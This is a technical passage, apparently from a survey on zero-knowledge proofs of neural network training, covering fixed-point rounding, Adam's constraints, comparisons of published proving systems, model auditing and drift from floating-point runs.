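Earlier experiments suggested this could be accurate enough for integer training. In *Is Integer Arithmetic Enough for Deep Learning Training?*, Ghaffari, Tayaranian and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with 8-bit layers and 16-bit integer updates, including momentum and weight decay. A ResNet18 network reached 94.8 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset, compared with 95.3 percent in floating point. However, they chose a new scale for each matrix from its largest entry, which a proof with one fixed scale doesn't do.

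More recent results are mixed:

- Nazemi and colleagues found that stochastic rounding of the 16-bit copy made BF16 learn as fast as FP16 in models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.
- *Clean* (2026) uses it for 8-bit optimizer states, because rounding to nearest can wipe out small changes there too.
- In Shang's continued training, it raised the loss from 2.434 to about 2.447, although it recovered roughly 90 percent of the loss gap between rounding to nearest and 32-bit weights when training from scratch.
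- In *MuonQ* (2026), it worsened perplexity from 40.93 to 42.99 with Muon, an optimizer that keeps the direction of an update but discards its size.

The noise from stochastic rounding also limits how close training can get to a minimum. Li and colleagues showed that once the learning rate is small, reducing it further makes stochastic rounding move weights less often but doesn't improve the odds that a move is in the right direction. Storing weights in high precision avoids this problem when the loss is quadratic. *On the Convergence of the Gradient Descent Method* (2023) proves a tighter convergence bound for a deliberately biased form of stochastic rounding in fixed point, but the bound depends on conditions that a real network may not meet.

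For a proof, carrying the remainder looks better than stochastic rounding. Stochastic rounding saves memory in ordinary training, but a prover already has the remainder, and carrying it adds no noise and needs no random numbers.

### Randomness that the prover cannot choose

If the prover could choose ρ, it could choose whether almost every result rounds up or down. In the example with a gradient of 250 units, it could leave the weight unchanged for 10,000 steps or lower it by 10,000 units, about 0.15, and every step would still satisfy the constraint. Melissaris and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping every operation in their training procedure deterministic.

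*Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) includes a commitment to the random values in its definition of a proof of training. That commitment isn't enough here, because the prover could try many seeds before committing to one.

The prover and verifier can instead create the seed together. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), a client commits to its share of the randomness and proves that it knows the committed value before it receives the server's share. The sum of two such shares modulo a fixed number is random if either party is honest. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) also has the prover commit first, and the verifier detects a departure from the agreed distribution with probability equal to the size of the departure.

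The seed for rounding could also come from a public source of randomness. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use timestamped public random bits to set the order of the training data, and they note that a hash function can replace the public source. The rounding seed could then be a hash of the prover's commitments, but a prover could change the random padding in a commitment and retry until it got a model it wanted.

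A network with 10 million weights needs 20 megabytes of 16-bit random numbers per step, so a practical system would generate them from a short seed. If the seed is public, the verifier can generate the numbers too, but this work grows with the size of the model and the number of steps. Otherwise, the proof must also show that the numbers were generated correctly from the seed.

Using fewer random bits would reduce the overhead. El Arar and colleagues report that, for a sum of n terms, about (log₂ n)/2 bits gives the best balance of overhead and accuracy, so a million updates would need about 10 bits. They also describe hardware designs that take the random bits from the low digits of the data. A proof could do the same and would not need a seed, but those digits may not be random enough, and a prover who controls the training data might be able to influence them.

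## How are Adam's square root and division proved?

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's momentum by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. A proof of an Adam step therefore needs a private square root and a private division for every weight. The integer constraints for roots and quotients handle both. It is harder to keep the squared gradients, which can be tiny, from rounding to zero.

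### Adam and AdamW

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two moving averages:

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero, so they are too small in early steps. At step t, Adam corrects this by dividing m′ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v′ by 1 − β₂ᵗ. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages, the update is

w′ = w − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε keeps the denominator above zero. AdamW also subtracts ηλw, so its weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient.

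Dividing by √v̂ makes the step close to η for steady gradients of any size, so gradients of 0.01 and 0.00001 both move the weight by about η. At S = 2¹⁶ and η = 0.001, this step is about 66 units, so Adam largely avoids the vanishing updates of plain gradient descent, but rounding becomes a problem for v.

### When the second average rounds to zero

Let M, V and G be the encoded versions of m, v and g at S = 2¹⁶. The first average needs one short constraint:

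9M + G + 5 = 10M′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 10.

G² has scale S², so the second average takes larger constants:

999SV + G² + 500S = 1,000SV′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 1,000S.

If V starts at zero, it stays there until G² reaches 500S, which requires a gradient of at least 5,725 units, or about 0.087. A steady gradient of 0.01 should bring v to 0.0001, which the format could represent as 7 units, but V stays at zero.

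A gradient of 0.01 still changes M, so the prover has to divide a nonzero number by √V + ε. An ε of 10⁻⁸ is 0.0007 of a unit, so it rounds to zero, as V does. The divisor is then zero, and even an honest prover can't complete the proof.

Weights that once had large gradients have the opposite problem. When the gradient falls to zero, V should shrink by a thousandth at each step. If V is 500 units, that is half a unit, so V stays at 500 if ties round up. This represents v = 0.0076, whose square root is 0.087. If the gradient later settles at 0.001, Adam should take steps of about η, but the fixed-point run divides by 0.087 and takes steps 87 times smaller.

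### A larger scale for the second average

The prover can avoid most of this by storing v at scale S². With U for this encoding, the constraint becomes

999U + G² + 500 = 1,000U′ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 1,000.

A gradient of 23 units, or 0.00035, is now enough to raise U above zero. Without gradients, U still stops falling at 500, but this now represents a v of about 0.0000001, whose square root is 0.00034. The minimum gradient and this square root are both 256 times smaller than before.

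The larger scale adds little overhead. If gradients stay below 8, v stays below 64 and takes 38 bits instead of 22. The remainder shrinks from 26 bits to 10, so the range checks cover 48 bits in both versions. The largest terms in the equation also stay the same size, and fit in a 64-bit field but not a 31-bit one. The main overhead is 16 extra bits per weight in the commitments that carry v from step to step.

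Smaller gradients still cause trouble. For example, a steady gradient of 22 units leaves U at zero while M rises to 18. Carrying the remainder r into the next step, as in gradient descent, fixes this because no part of G² is lost.

The trainer can also enlarge the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant scales m and √v by the same factor, so the update stays the same apart from the effect of ε. Keller and Sun (2021), in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, use this property to avoid dividing by the batch size. They sum the gradients over a batch of 128 examples instead of averaging them, which makes v 16,384 times larger.

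### Bias correction, epsilon and division

The bias corrections depend only on the step number, so they are public constants. The verifier can fold them into the learning rate:

ηₜ = η√(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)

The update is then w − ηₜm′/(√v′ + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ)), which avoids two divisions and two roundings per weight. Common training software uses this form but leaves out the factor √(1 − β₂ᵗ) on ε. At the first step, this is equivalent to making ε about 32 times larger in the original formula. The training procedure must specify which version it uses.

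U′ already has scale S², so its integer square root D has scale S without further multiplication. The smallest ε the prover can add to D is one unit, or 0.000015, which is about 1,500 times the usual value. Adding this unit also offsets the error from rounding down, which can leave D almost one unit too low. D + 1 is therefore above the true root by at most one unit, and it can never be zero.

Some systems put ε inside the root and divide by √(v + ε). At scale S², 10⁻⁸ is 43 units, so it does not round to zero. But this changes the optimizer. When v is zero, the denominator is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵, the step shrinks from nearly η to about a tenth of η. To match the original at v = 0, the ε inside the root would have to be 10⁻¹⁶, which rounds to zero even at scale S².

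A third option is to define the update as zero when D is zero. Melissaris and colleagues give a suitable test, in which the prover supplies a flag y and a value u that satisfy y = uD and (1 − y)D = 0. If D is zero, the first equation forces y to be 0. Otherwise the second forces it to be 1, and u is the inverse of D. But weights with very small gradients would then stop changing.

### The full set of constraints

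The last constraint combines the learning rate and AdamW's weight decay. Both are public, so the verifier can encode them at a finer scale, such as T = 2²⁴. H is the encoded ηₜ, and L is the encoded ηλ. The table gives the constraints for one weight, where Q is the quotient m′/(√v′ + ε).

| Stage | Constraint | Range checks |
|---|---|---|
| First average | 9M + G + 5 = 10M′ + r₁ | M′; r₁ below 10 |
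| Second average | 999U + G² + 500 = 1,000U′ + r₂ | U′; r₂ below 1,000 |
| Square root | U′ = D² + d | D; d and 2D − d not negative |
| Division | SM′ = Q(D + 1) + r₃ | Q; r₃ and D − r₃ not negative |
| New weight | (T − L)W − HQ + T/2 = TW′ + r₄ | W′; r₄ below T |

For each weight, Adam's update takes five roundings, twelve range checks and three products of private values: G², D² and Q(D + 1). Gradient descent with momentum takes two roundings and four range checks. Applying Adam's original formulas and rounding after every operation would take eleven roundings. Weight decay adds almost no work to the proof because it only changes a public constant.

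With the bounds used above, the twelve checks per weight cover about 230 bits. A network with 10 million weights needs 120 million range checks per step for the optimizer alone. A LoRA adapter with 131,072 trained values needs far fewer, about 1.6 million.

The range check on Q needs a bound on the quotient's size. In exact arithmetic, |m|/√v never exceeds about 7.3 at the usual settings, so a range from −8 to 8 is enough. Rounding can push the quotient past this bound. With a steady gradient of 22 units and no carried remainder, D is zero and M is 18, so Q represents 18. An honest prover would then fail the check. If the range were wider, the check would pass, but the weight would move 18 times too far.

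### One weight through a full step

Suppose the run is at step 100 with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The weight is 0.5, so W = 32,768, and the gradient is 1,000 units, or about 0.015. After the previous step, M = 807 and U = 90,123. The bias corrections give ηₜ = 0.0003086, so H = 5,177, and L = 168.

| Stage | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First average | 9 × 807 + 1,000 + 5 = 8,268 | M′ = 826, r₁ = 8 |
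| Second average | 999 × 90,123 + 1,000² + 500 = 91,033,377 | U′ = 91,033, r₂ = 377 |
| Square root | 91,033 = 301² + 432 | D = 301, d = 432, 2D − d = 170 |
| Division | 65,536 × 826 = 179,247 × 302 + 142 | Q = 179,247 (about 2.735), r₃ = 142 |
| New weight | −(168 × 32,768 + 5,177 × 179,247)/2²⁴ = −55.64 | W′ = 32,712, r₄ = 14,445,961 |

The weight falls by 56 units. With the same starting values, real arithmetic gives 55.71 units, so the stored result is as close as this scale allows.

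If the prover stored v at scale S, V would stay at zero for gradients of this size. The denominator would then be only ε, which is one unit, and the quotient would be 826. The weight would fall by 0.255 in one step, from 0.5 to 0.245, instead of the correct 0.00085. A small ε therefore lets the prover complete the proof but doesn't ensure that the training run is sensible.

The division also magnifies leftover momentum. If the gradient becomes exactly zero, rounding can leave M stuck at 5 units and U at 500. Then D is 22 and the quotient is 5/23, or about 0.22. Late in training, when ηₜ is close to 0.001, the weight falls by 14 units per step, which adds up to about 2.1 over 10,000 steps. In floating point, m shrinks by 10% per step and √v by only 0.05%, so the quotient soon becomes negligible. Gradients are often exactly zero, for example when a ReLU neuron is inactive or a token doesn't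 appear in the batch. Carrying the remainders of both averages prevents this drift.

### Looking up the reciprocal root

The prover can look up 1/√v and multiply it by m′ instead of computing a root and dividing by it. As in Solberg's table method, the prover first writes U′ as a power of 4 times a number in a fixed range, here from 1 to 4.

In the worked step, 91,033 is 4⁸ × 1.38905. Interpolation in the table gives 1/√1.38905 ≈ 0.84848. Dividing this by 2⁸ and multiplying by 826 gives a quotient of 2.7377. The real value is 2.7387, while the integer method gave 2.7351. Most of the error in the table method comes from rounding M′.

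The table's advantage grows as v gets smaller. When D is around 20, an error of one unit changes the step by about 5 percent, while the table's relative error stays nearly the same. The integer method can match this by multiplying U′ by another 2¹⁶ before taking the root, which adds 8 bits to D and to several range checks.

The exponent needs its own constraints, because a wrong power of 4 gives a step that is wrong by a power of 2. Keller and Sun corrected such errors in a protocol from *Faster Secure Multiparty Computation of Adaptive Gradient Descent* (2020).

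### The AdamW circuit in Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* appears to be the only published proof-system paper that describes constraints for AdamW. Its system trains low-rank adapters and takes the reciprocal root from an interpolated table. When the researchers changed the learning rate or β₂ during a run, the proofs failed, as they should.

The paper's formula for AdamW divides by √v̂ + ε, but its table contains 1/√(v̂ + ε). With the paper's ε of 10⁻⁸, these differ by up to a factor of 10,000 when v̂ is close to zero.

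A more serious doubt is whether the number format is precise enough for Adam's small values. The system uses 14 fractional bits by default, and the paper suggests that larger models may need 20 for AdamW to be stable. An ε of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero at either precision. With 14 bits and the paper's β₂ of 0.95, a running average of squared gradients that starts at zero stays at zero if the gradients are smaller than about 0.025 in magnitude.

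Few gradients would be that large. The paper clips gradients at 1.0, which usually means that the squared gradients in a step sum to at most 1. In that case, no more than 1,638 gradients per step can reach the threshold, however many values the adapters contain. Almost all the second averages would stay at zero, so the circuit would have to compute the reciprocal of zero.

Yet the paper reports perplexity only 2.2 percent higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The increase was 2.8 percent with 12 bits and 2.1 percent with 20 bits. The system may store v at a larger scale, as in the constraints above, but the paper doesn't mention one. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the circuit works as described.

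Other omissions make the results hard to check. The paper doesn't name the base model or the proof software, and it gives no constraint count for the optimizer. It promises Dockerfiles for reproducing the builds but doesn't link to them.

### Evidence from secure multiparty computation

Better evidence on Adam in fixed point comes from secure multiparty computation, in which several parties train a model together without seeing one another's data. The arithmetic is similar to that of a proof, but the operations take different amounts of work. A prover knows v and can supply its root, whereas in multiparty computation nobody knows v, so the parties have to compute the root step by step on hidden values.

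Keller and Sun trained image classifiers with 16 fractional bits. They moved ε inside the root so that they needed only a reciprocal root and no separate division. Computing one reciprocal root takes about as much communication as 49 integer multiplications. Their main optimizer was AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that divides by the root of the largest second-moment average so far. The table compares it with plain gradient descent.

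| Task | Optimizer | Time per pass through the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Gradient descent | 343 seconds | 98.5% after 5 passes |
| | AMSGrad | 513 seconds | 99.0% after 5 passes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Gradient descent | 1,603 seconds | 64.9% after 10 passes |
| | Adam | 2,431 seconds | 64.7% after 10 passes |
| | AMSGrad | 2,473 seconds | 63.6% after 10 passes |

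The adaptive optimizers took about 50 percent longer per pass and helped on only one of the two tasks. On the digits, AMSGrad eventually reached 99.2 percent, within 0.2 points of ordinary training.

These results show that 16 fractional bits can be enough, but two of Keller and Sun's choices helped. They summed gradients over the batch, which lowered the average gradient needed to contribute to the second average from 0.087 to about 0.0007. They also used stochastic rounding, which sometimes rounds small squares up instead of to zero. In their tests with plain gradient descent, rounding to nearest with 16 bits did worse than the other settings, and training with 8 bits diverged. Their ε of 10⁻⁸ still rounds to zero, and they specify their reciprocal square root only for inputs of at least 2⁻¹⁵, so a second average of zero is outside its range.

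AMSGrad would take more constraints to prove than Adam. The prover would have to show which of two numbers is larger, using two more range checks, and carry a third value between steps. But it wouldn't matter that rounding stops the second average from shrinking, because AMSGrad never lets the denominator shrink.

*Adam in Private* (Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues, 2021) runs Adam without changing its formulas. Its three-party protocol scales each hidden input to a convenient range, then combines a table lookup with a series expansion, which gives about 23 bits of accuracy. A small network reached 95.64 percent accuracy on MNIST after one pass, in 117 seconds. This matched ordinary training and took less than six times as long. A proof with a normalised table relies on the same idea, so it could reach similar precision.

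### Are other optimizers easier to encode?

Another approach is to choose an optimizer that suits the arithmetic. *QUOTIENT* (2019) designed its optimizer and two-party protocol together, and reported accuracy about 6 points higher than earlier two-party training and more than 50 times faster training over a wide-area network. Attrapadung and colleagues describe the optimizer as an approximation to AMSGrad. QUOTIENT's optimizer also normalises gradients, but Keller and Sun, who used more precise weights, saw no similar benefit from normalisation. An optimizer designed for one number format may therefore be less useful in another.

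Sign-based optimizers need far fewer constraints than Adam. They move each weight by η in the direction given by the sign of the gradient or momentum. With momentum, this takes one rounding and about four range checks per weight, and it needs no squaring, square root or division. If η is a whole number of units, the weight update itself is exact.

With these optimizers, a tiny rounding error can flip a sign, which changes the update by 131 units at η = 0.001. The proved run could therefore move away from a floating-point run more quickly, although Adam is just as sensitive at its first step, where its update is also close to η times the sign of the gradient.

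Muon is harder to judge. It has no square root or division for each weight, but it turns each momentum matrix into one whose rows or columns are nearly perpendicular and of equal length, usually through five rounds of three matrix products each. Sumcheck handles the products well, but the prover must rescale their results. For a square matrix, this takes 15 roundings and 30 range checks per weight, compared with 5 and 12 for Adam. Rescaling less often would reduce these counts but require a larger field. Training runs with Muon also usually keep AdamW for embeddings and other parameters that don't suit Muon, so their proofs would still need Adam's constraints.

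## What have published systems proved, and at what cost?

Researchers have built proofs of training steps for image classifiers, recurrent networks and language models. Reported proving times range from under a second to 22 minutes per step, but the steps require very different amounts of computation.

The table compares six systems. Sun and colleagues developed zkDL, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed ZkAudit, and Li and Fan developed SUMMER. Kaizen's figures come mainly from the preprint abstract of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Liao and colleagues apparently published zkLoRA at NDSS 2026 under the name VeriLoRA, and its times come from a rerun of the code in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The last column describes the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. A dash marks an entry that the Kaizen or SUMMER abstract doesn't give.

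| | zkDL | Kaizen | ZkAudit | SUMMER | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fully connected, 8 hidden layers | VGG-11 | MobileNet v2 | Character-level recurrent network | LLaMA-2 with LoRA | Unnamed language model with LoRA |
| Parameters | 10 million | 10 million | 3.5 million | 12 million | 7 billion, mostly frozen | Not stated |
| Batch | 64 images | 16 images | 1 image | – | 1 sequence of 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
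| Loss | Square | Unclear | Softmax | Softmax | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Optimizer | Not specified | Gradient descent | Gradient descent | – | Gradient descent | AdamW |
| Number format | S = 2¹⁶, 32 bits | – | S = 2¹⁵ | – | 16-bit lookup tables | 14 fractional bits by default |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU | – | Commodity hardware | – | One A100 GPU | Two to four 80 GB GPUs |
| Proving time per step | 0.86 s | 22 min (preprint), 15 min (later) | 328.3 s | 70.1 s | 253 s | 16.8–31.2 s |
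| Proof size | 8.7 kB per step, with commitments | 1.36 MB per run | 9.03 kB per step | 165 kB per run | Not reported | 4–6 MB per run |
| Verification time | 0.19 s per step | 103 ms per run | 9.8 ms per step | 20 ms per run | 39.7 s per step | Under 200 ms per run |

### Why the times are hard to compare

A step covers 64 small images in zkDL, 16 images in Kaizen and one larger image in ZkAudit. Comparing parameter counts doesn't correct for these differences, because a convolutional network uses each filter weight many times per image. In the forward pass, zkDL's network does one multiplication per weight for each image, or about 670 million for the batch. MobileNet v2, the network in ZkAudit, has a third as many weights but needs about 300 million multiplications for a single image. A zkDL step therefore has about twice as many forward multiplications as a ZkAudit step, but the ZkAudit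 step takes about 380 times as long to prove.

Several differences could explain this gap, but no experiment separates their effects. zkDL runs on a GPU, proves matrix products with sumcheck and avoids softmax, while ZkAudit uses general-purpose proof software and includes softmax.

zkDL's time also depends on stacking. A proof that follows the computation in order takes 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within a step reduces this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps to 0.84. Larger stacks mainly help the verifier. Between 16 and 1,024 steps, verification falls from 0.84 to 0.19 seconds per step, and commitments shrink from 61 to 8.7 kB per step.

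For language models, proving time depends more on input length than on the number of parameters. In the tests in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, VeriLoRA took 38 seconds to prove a training step of the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 tokens and 253 seconds on 2,048 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds on 2,048 tokens, 29 percent longer than the smaller model. These times exclude the initial commitment to the model's weights, which took 156 to 554 seconds in the original benchmarks. VeriLoRA's published protocol has no proof for normalisation or the output loss, so proving a complete step would probably take longer.

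*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports proving times 8 to 15 times shorter than VeriLoRA's at the same input length, even though it includes AdamW. It used more GPUs, and it doesn't name its base model, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from model size. Given the doubts about its AdamW circuit, these times are weak evidence of how long proving Adam would take.

Proof sizes and verification times also cover different things. Kaizen and SUMMER produce one proof for the whole run so far, and it stays the same size however long the run is. In zkDL, the data and checking time grow with the number of steps. For a run of 1,024 steps at the rates in the table:

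- zkDL would take 15 minutes to prove and about 3 minutes to verify, with 9 MB of commitments and proofs.
- SUMMER would take 20 hours to prove and 20 milliseconds to verify.
- Kaizen would take more than 10 days to prove and about a tenth of a second to verify.
- VeriLoRA would take 3 days to prove and 11 hours to verify.

### Kaizen's two proving times

Kaizen's February 2024 preprint reports 22 minutes per iteration. Liang and colleagues, citing the version published later that year, report about 15 minutes. Their comparison table lists 882 seconds for proving and another 218 for commitments, a total of 18.3 minutes, so leaving out the commitments explains only part of the difference.

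The rest probably reflects changes to the system between the two versions. Liang and colleagues also list a larger proof than the preprint (1.63 MB instead of 1.36 MB) and a longer verification time (130 milliseconds instead of 103). Faster hardware alone wouldn't make the proof larger. The 15-minute figure is therefore the better one for the published system, or about 18 minutes including commitments.

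Their table also wrongly pairs ZkAudit's 328-second proof for an image with a verification time of 6.0 milliseconds, which belongs to a recommender model. The image proof takes 9.8 milliseconds to verify.

### Which optimizers do the proofs cover?

ZkAudit and Kaizen prove plain gradient descent. VeriLoRA proves its updates with the same protocol it uses for matrix products. That protocol has no square root or private division, so it can't cover Adam. According to its abstract, SUMMER includes parameter updates in the proof, but the abstract doesn't specify the update rule. Only *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes AdamW.

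zkDL is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues say only that parameter updates are "based on the selected optimizer", and they don't name one for their experiments. Their completeness theorem assumes that ReLU and its backward pass are the only operations that aren't sums or products. This rules out Adam. Strictly, it also rules out rounding an ordinary gradient descent update back to the working scale.

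That rounding would add a lot of work. For a batch of 64, zkDL's eight ReLU layers need about 50 million bits per step. The network has 10.5 million weights, and a 16-bit remainder for each would add 168 million bits, before any range check on the new weights. Adam would need about 230 bits of range checks per weight, or 2.4 billion in total. The reported 0.86 seconds therefore probably doesn't include a fully checked update, and certainly shouldn't be taken as the time for an Adam step.

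With LoRA, this problem mostly disappears because few weights change. VeriLoRA's update takes a fraction of a second, while the forward and backward passes take minutes.

### The price of precision

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured how the scale factor affects proving time for a single training example:

| Scale factor | MobileNet v2 | Recommender model |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹¹ | – | 3.16 s |
| 2¹² | 47.5 s | 5.54 s |
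| 2¹³ | 87.8 s | 10.49 s |
| 2¹⁴ | 167.0 s | 23.79 s |
| 2¹⁵ | 328.3 s | – |

Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the proving time, because it doubles the length of ZkAudit's lookup tables. The tables share a grid with the rest of the computation, and the number of rows in the grid must be a power of two. Once a table is the longest part of the grid, doubling its length doubles the number of rows. The image proof stays at 9.03 kB and takes about 10 milliseconds to check at every scale.

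Proving one pass through one of their datasets, which has 1,020 flower photographs, would take about 13 hours at 2¹² and 93 hours at 2¹⁵, working one image at a time. Smaller versions of MobileNet and lower precision reduce the cost. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a trainer could prove a fine-tuning run for as little as $282 in cloud computing while staying within 1 percent of floating-point accuracy.

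This large overhead comes from ZkAudit's design. zkDL uses bits instead of tables, so doubling the scale factor would add only two bits to the 48 needed for each pre-activation, or about 4 percent. Digit-by-digit lookups also avoid doubling the table. Sun and colleagues didn't measure proving time at different scale factors, so the saving is unknown.

### Where the proving time goes

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* breaks VeriLoRA's proving time down by type of cryptographic work. "Opening" means proving that values used in the proof match the earlier commitments.

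| 7-billion-parameter model | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total proving time | 38 s | 253 s |
| Opening the model's weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Computing the witness | 3.6% of the total | 16.0% of the total |

Lookups take another 27 to 39 percent. The time to open the weights stays constant because the number of weights doesn't depend on the input. The number of activations and gradients grows with the input, and the number of attention scores grows with the square of the input's length.

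The 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 45 GB of GPU memory to prove a step on 2,048 tokens, so the proof couldn't run on a 40 GB card.

Liang and colleagues give the best breakdown of proving time by neural-network operation, though they prove only the forward pass. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds in total. Linear layers took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, the matrix products in attention 4.6 to 10.3, normalisation 2.6 to 3.1, and activation functions 3.0 to 5.0. Softmax took more than half the total, even though the network consists mostly of matrix products. Softmax's share would probably be smaller in a full training step, because the backward pass adds more matrix products but no new exponentials.

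### Proving the finished model instead

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT (October 2026), avoids the backward pass and the optimizer by proving a property of the finished model. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses a loss function and a range of acceptable values. The trainer turns the model's architecture and this loss function into constraints.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
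3. The auditor chooses the test text and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer proves the loss that the committed model reaches on this text. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the loss is within the range.

The trainer commits to the model before seeing the test text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. The auditor needs fresh text for each new model, since the trainer has seen the old text and could train on it.

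Proving time does not depend on the length of the training run. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it is an estimated 131 seconds, with verification in under half a second. For the smaller models, the proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds. The trainer can reuse that commitment in later audits.

These whole-model times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately on synthetic data, interpolated some times from other sizes, and added up the results. They conclude that their system certifies a model in less time than earlier systems take to prove one training step of a much smaller model. That is true of Kaizen and of ZkAudit at its highest precision, but their comparison omits zkDL, which proves a step in under a second when many steps are stacked.

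A valid proof shows that the committed model performs as claimed on the auditor's text. With other loss functions, the auditor can test whether the model performs differently for two groups or shows signs of having memorised a particular passage. The trainer can also commit to an earlier model and prove that the new one performs better. Like the proofs of training, this proof covers an integer version of the weights, not a floating-point original.

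A model that scores well on the text an auditor chooses may do poorly on other kinds of text. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on specialist text lowered the loss on that kind of text but raised the loss on the original kind from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only the specialist text would miss this increase.

The same weights would pass whether the trainer used the declared data and optimizer, trained on prohibited data, or copied the model from someone else. Even a proof that the new model outperforms an earlier one doesn't show that the new model was trained from the earlier one. zkLLMPoT could therefore help a company support a claim about its model's performance, but not rebut an accusation that it stole the model from a rival.

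## How far does the proved run drift from floating-point training?

A fixed-point run begins to differ from its floating-point equivalent at the first rounding. The growing gap, called drift, depends on the shape of the loss and on whether the rounding errors cancel. Floating-point runs on different hardware also drift apart, so there is no single correct run to measure drift against.

### Three ways to compare two runs

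Researchers can compare two trained models by their weights, by their outputs on particular inputs, or by their accuracy on a test set, and the results can be very different. Two classifiers with 90 percent accuracy could label up to 20 percent of the images differently if they misclassify different ones. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, changes the weight matrices but not the outputs.

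The right comparison depends on the purpose. A verifier who checks a released model against a commitment needs every weight to match exactly. A rejected loan applicant cares about the output for their own application. A trainer deciding whether fixed point is good enough mostly needs to know the accuracy.

### How rounding errors build up

Let w(t) be the floating-point weights after t steps, treated here as exact, and let v(t) be the fixed-point weights. Both runs use gradient descent with the same batches and learning rate:

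w(t+1) = w(t) − ηg(w(t))

v(t+1) = v(t) − ηg(v(t)) + δ(t)

Here g is the gradient and δ(t) is the new rounding error. It combines the error from rounding the update with η times any error in the gradient. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the change in the drift, e = v − w:

e(t+1) = e(t) − η[g(v(t)) − g(w(t))] + δ(t)

While the runs are close together, the difference between their gradients is approximately He(t), where H is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Therefore

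e(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH)e(t) + δ(t),

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the old error by 1 − ηh and adds a new one. For momentum or Adam, e must also include the errors in the optimizer state.

The table gives the total error, in units, for a single weight with η = 0.01. For unbiased errors, which are random and evenly spread between −½ and ½ unit, it gives the standard deviation of the total. For rounding down, which gives errors between −1 and 0, it gives the average total.

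| Curvature h | Factor per step | Rounding errors | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Unbiased | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| | | Rounded down | −32 | −50 | −50 |
| 0 | 1 | Unbiased | 2.9 | 9.1 | 29 |
| | | Rounded down | −50 | −500 | −5,000 |
| −0.1 | 1.001 | Unbiased | 3.0 | 16 | 141,000 |
| | | Rounded down | −53 | −858 | −11 million |

With positive curvature, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the gradient pulls both runs towards the same minimum. The drift stops growing when this pull balances the new rounding errors. If each rounding error is at most half a unit, the drift cannot exceed 0.5/0.01 = 50 units.

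Where the loss is flat, the gradient doesn't pull the runs back together. Unbiased errors add up like a random walk, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total of biased errors grows in proportion to the number of steps. At S = 2¹⁶, an error of 5,000 units of 1/S is about 0.08.

Where curvature is negative, the loss is shaped like a ridge, and two runs on opposite sides move further apart. The earliest errors matter most because they have the most time to grow. An error of half a unit in the first step becomes about 11,000 units after 10,000 steps. The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic because the runs would reach a region with different curvature long before they were that far apart. Errors also grow if ηh is greater than 2, since each step then overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, but this makes the floating-point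 run unstable too.

The unbiased rows underestimate drift for some runs that round to nearest. Suppose the loss is ½w², so the curvature is 1 and the gradient is w, and the weight starts at 1, or 65,536 units. Each step should multiply the weight by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, the floating-point weight is about 2.8 units. The fixed-point weight reaches 50 units after about 700 steps and stays there, because 49.5 rounds back up to 50. This stagnation produces the largest drift the bound allows. Metel also assumes that the rounding error in each update averages to zero, and justifies this only for stochastic rounding.

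### What happens with many weights

A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some positive constant μ in every direction. For fixed-point gradient descent with stochastic rounding on such a loss, Li and De Sa (2019), in *Dimension-Free Bounds for Low-Precision Training*, proved that the expected loss, at a random step of the run, exceeds the minimum by at most

D²/(2ηT) + ησ²/2 + uσ₁/2 + u²κ₁²μ/4.

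Here D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum, T is the number of steps and u is one unit. The constants σ and σ₁ measure the size of individual examples' gradients at the minimum, and κ₁ measures how quickly gradients can change relative to μ. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second is present even without rounding. The last two terms come from rounding, and each extra fractional bit halves the third and quarters the fourth.

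An earlier bound grows with the square root of the number of weights. Li and De Sa calculate that offsetting this factor would take about 13 extra bits for 100 million weights. Their own bound doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, but σ₁ and κ₁ can grow with that number in the worst case.

Neural network losses aren't strongly convex. For losses with many minima, Li and De Sa bound only the average size of the gradient. Two runs could both satisfy this bound and still end up at different minima.

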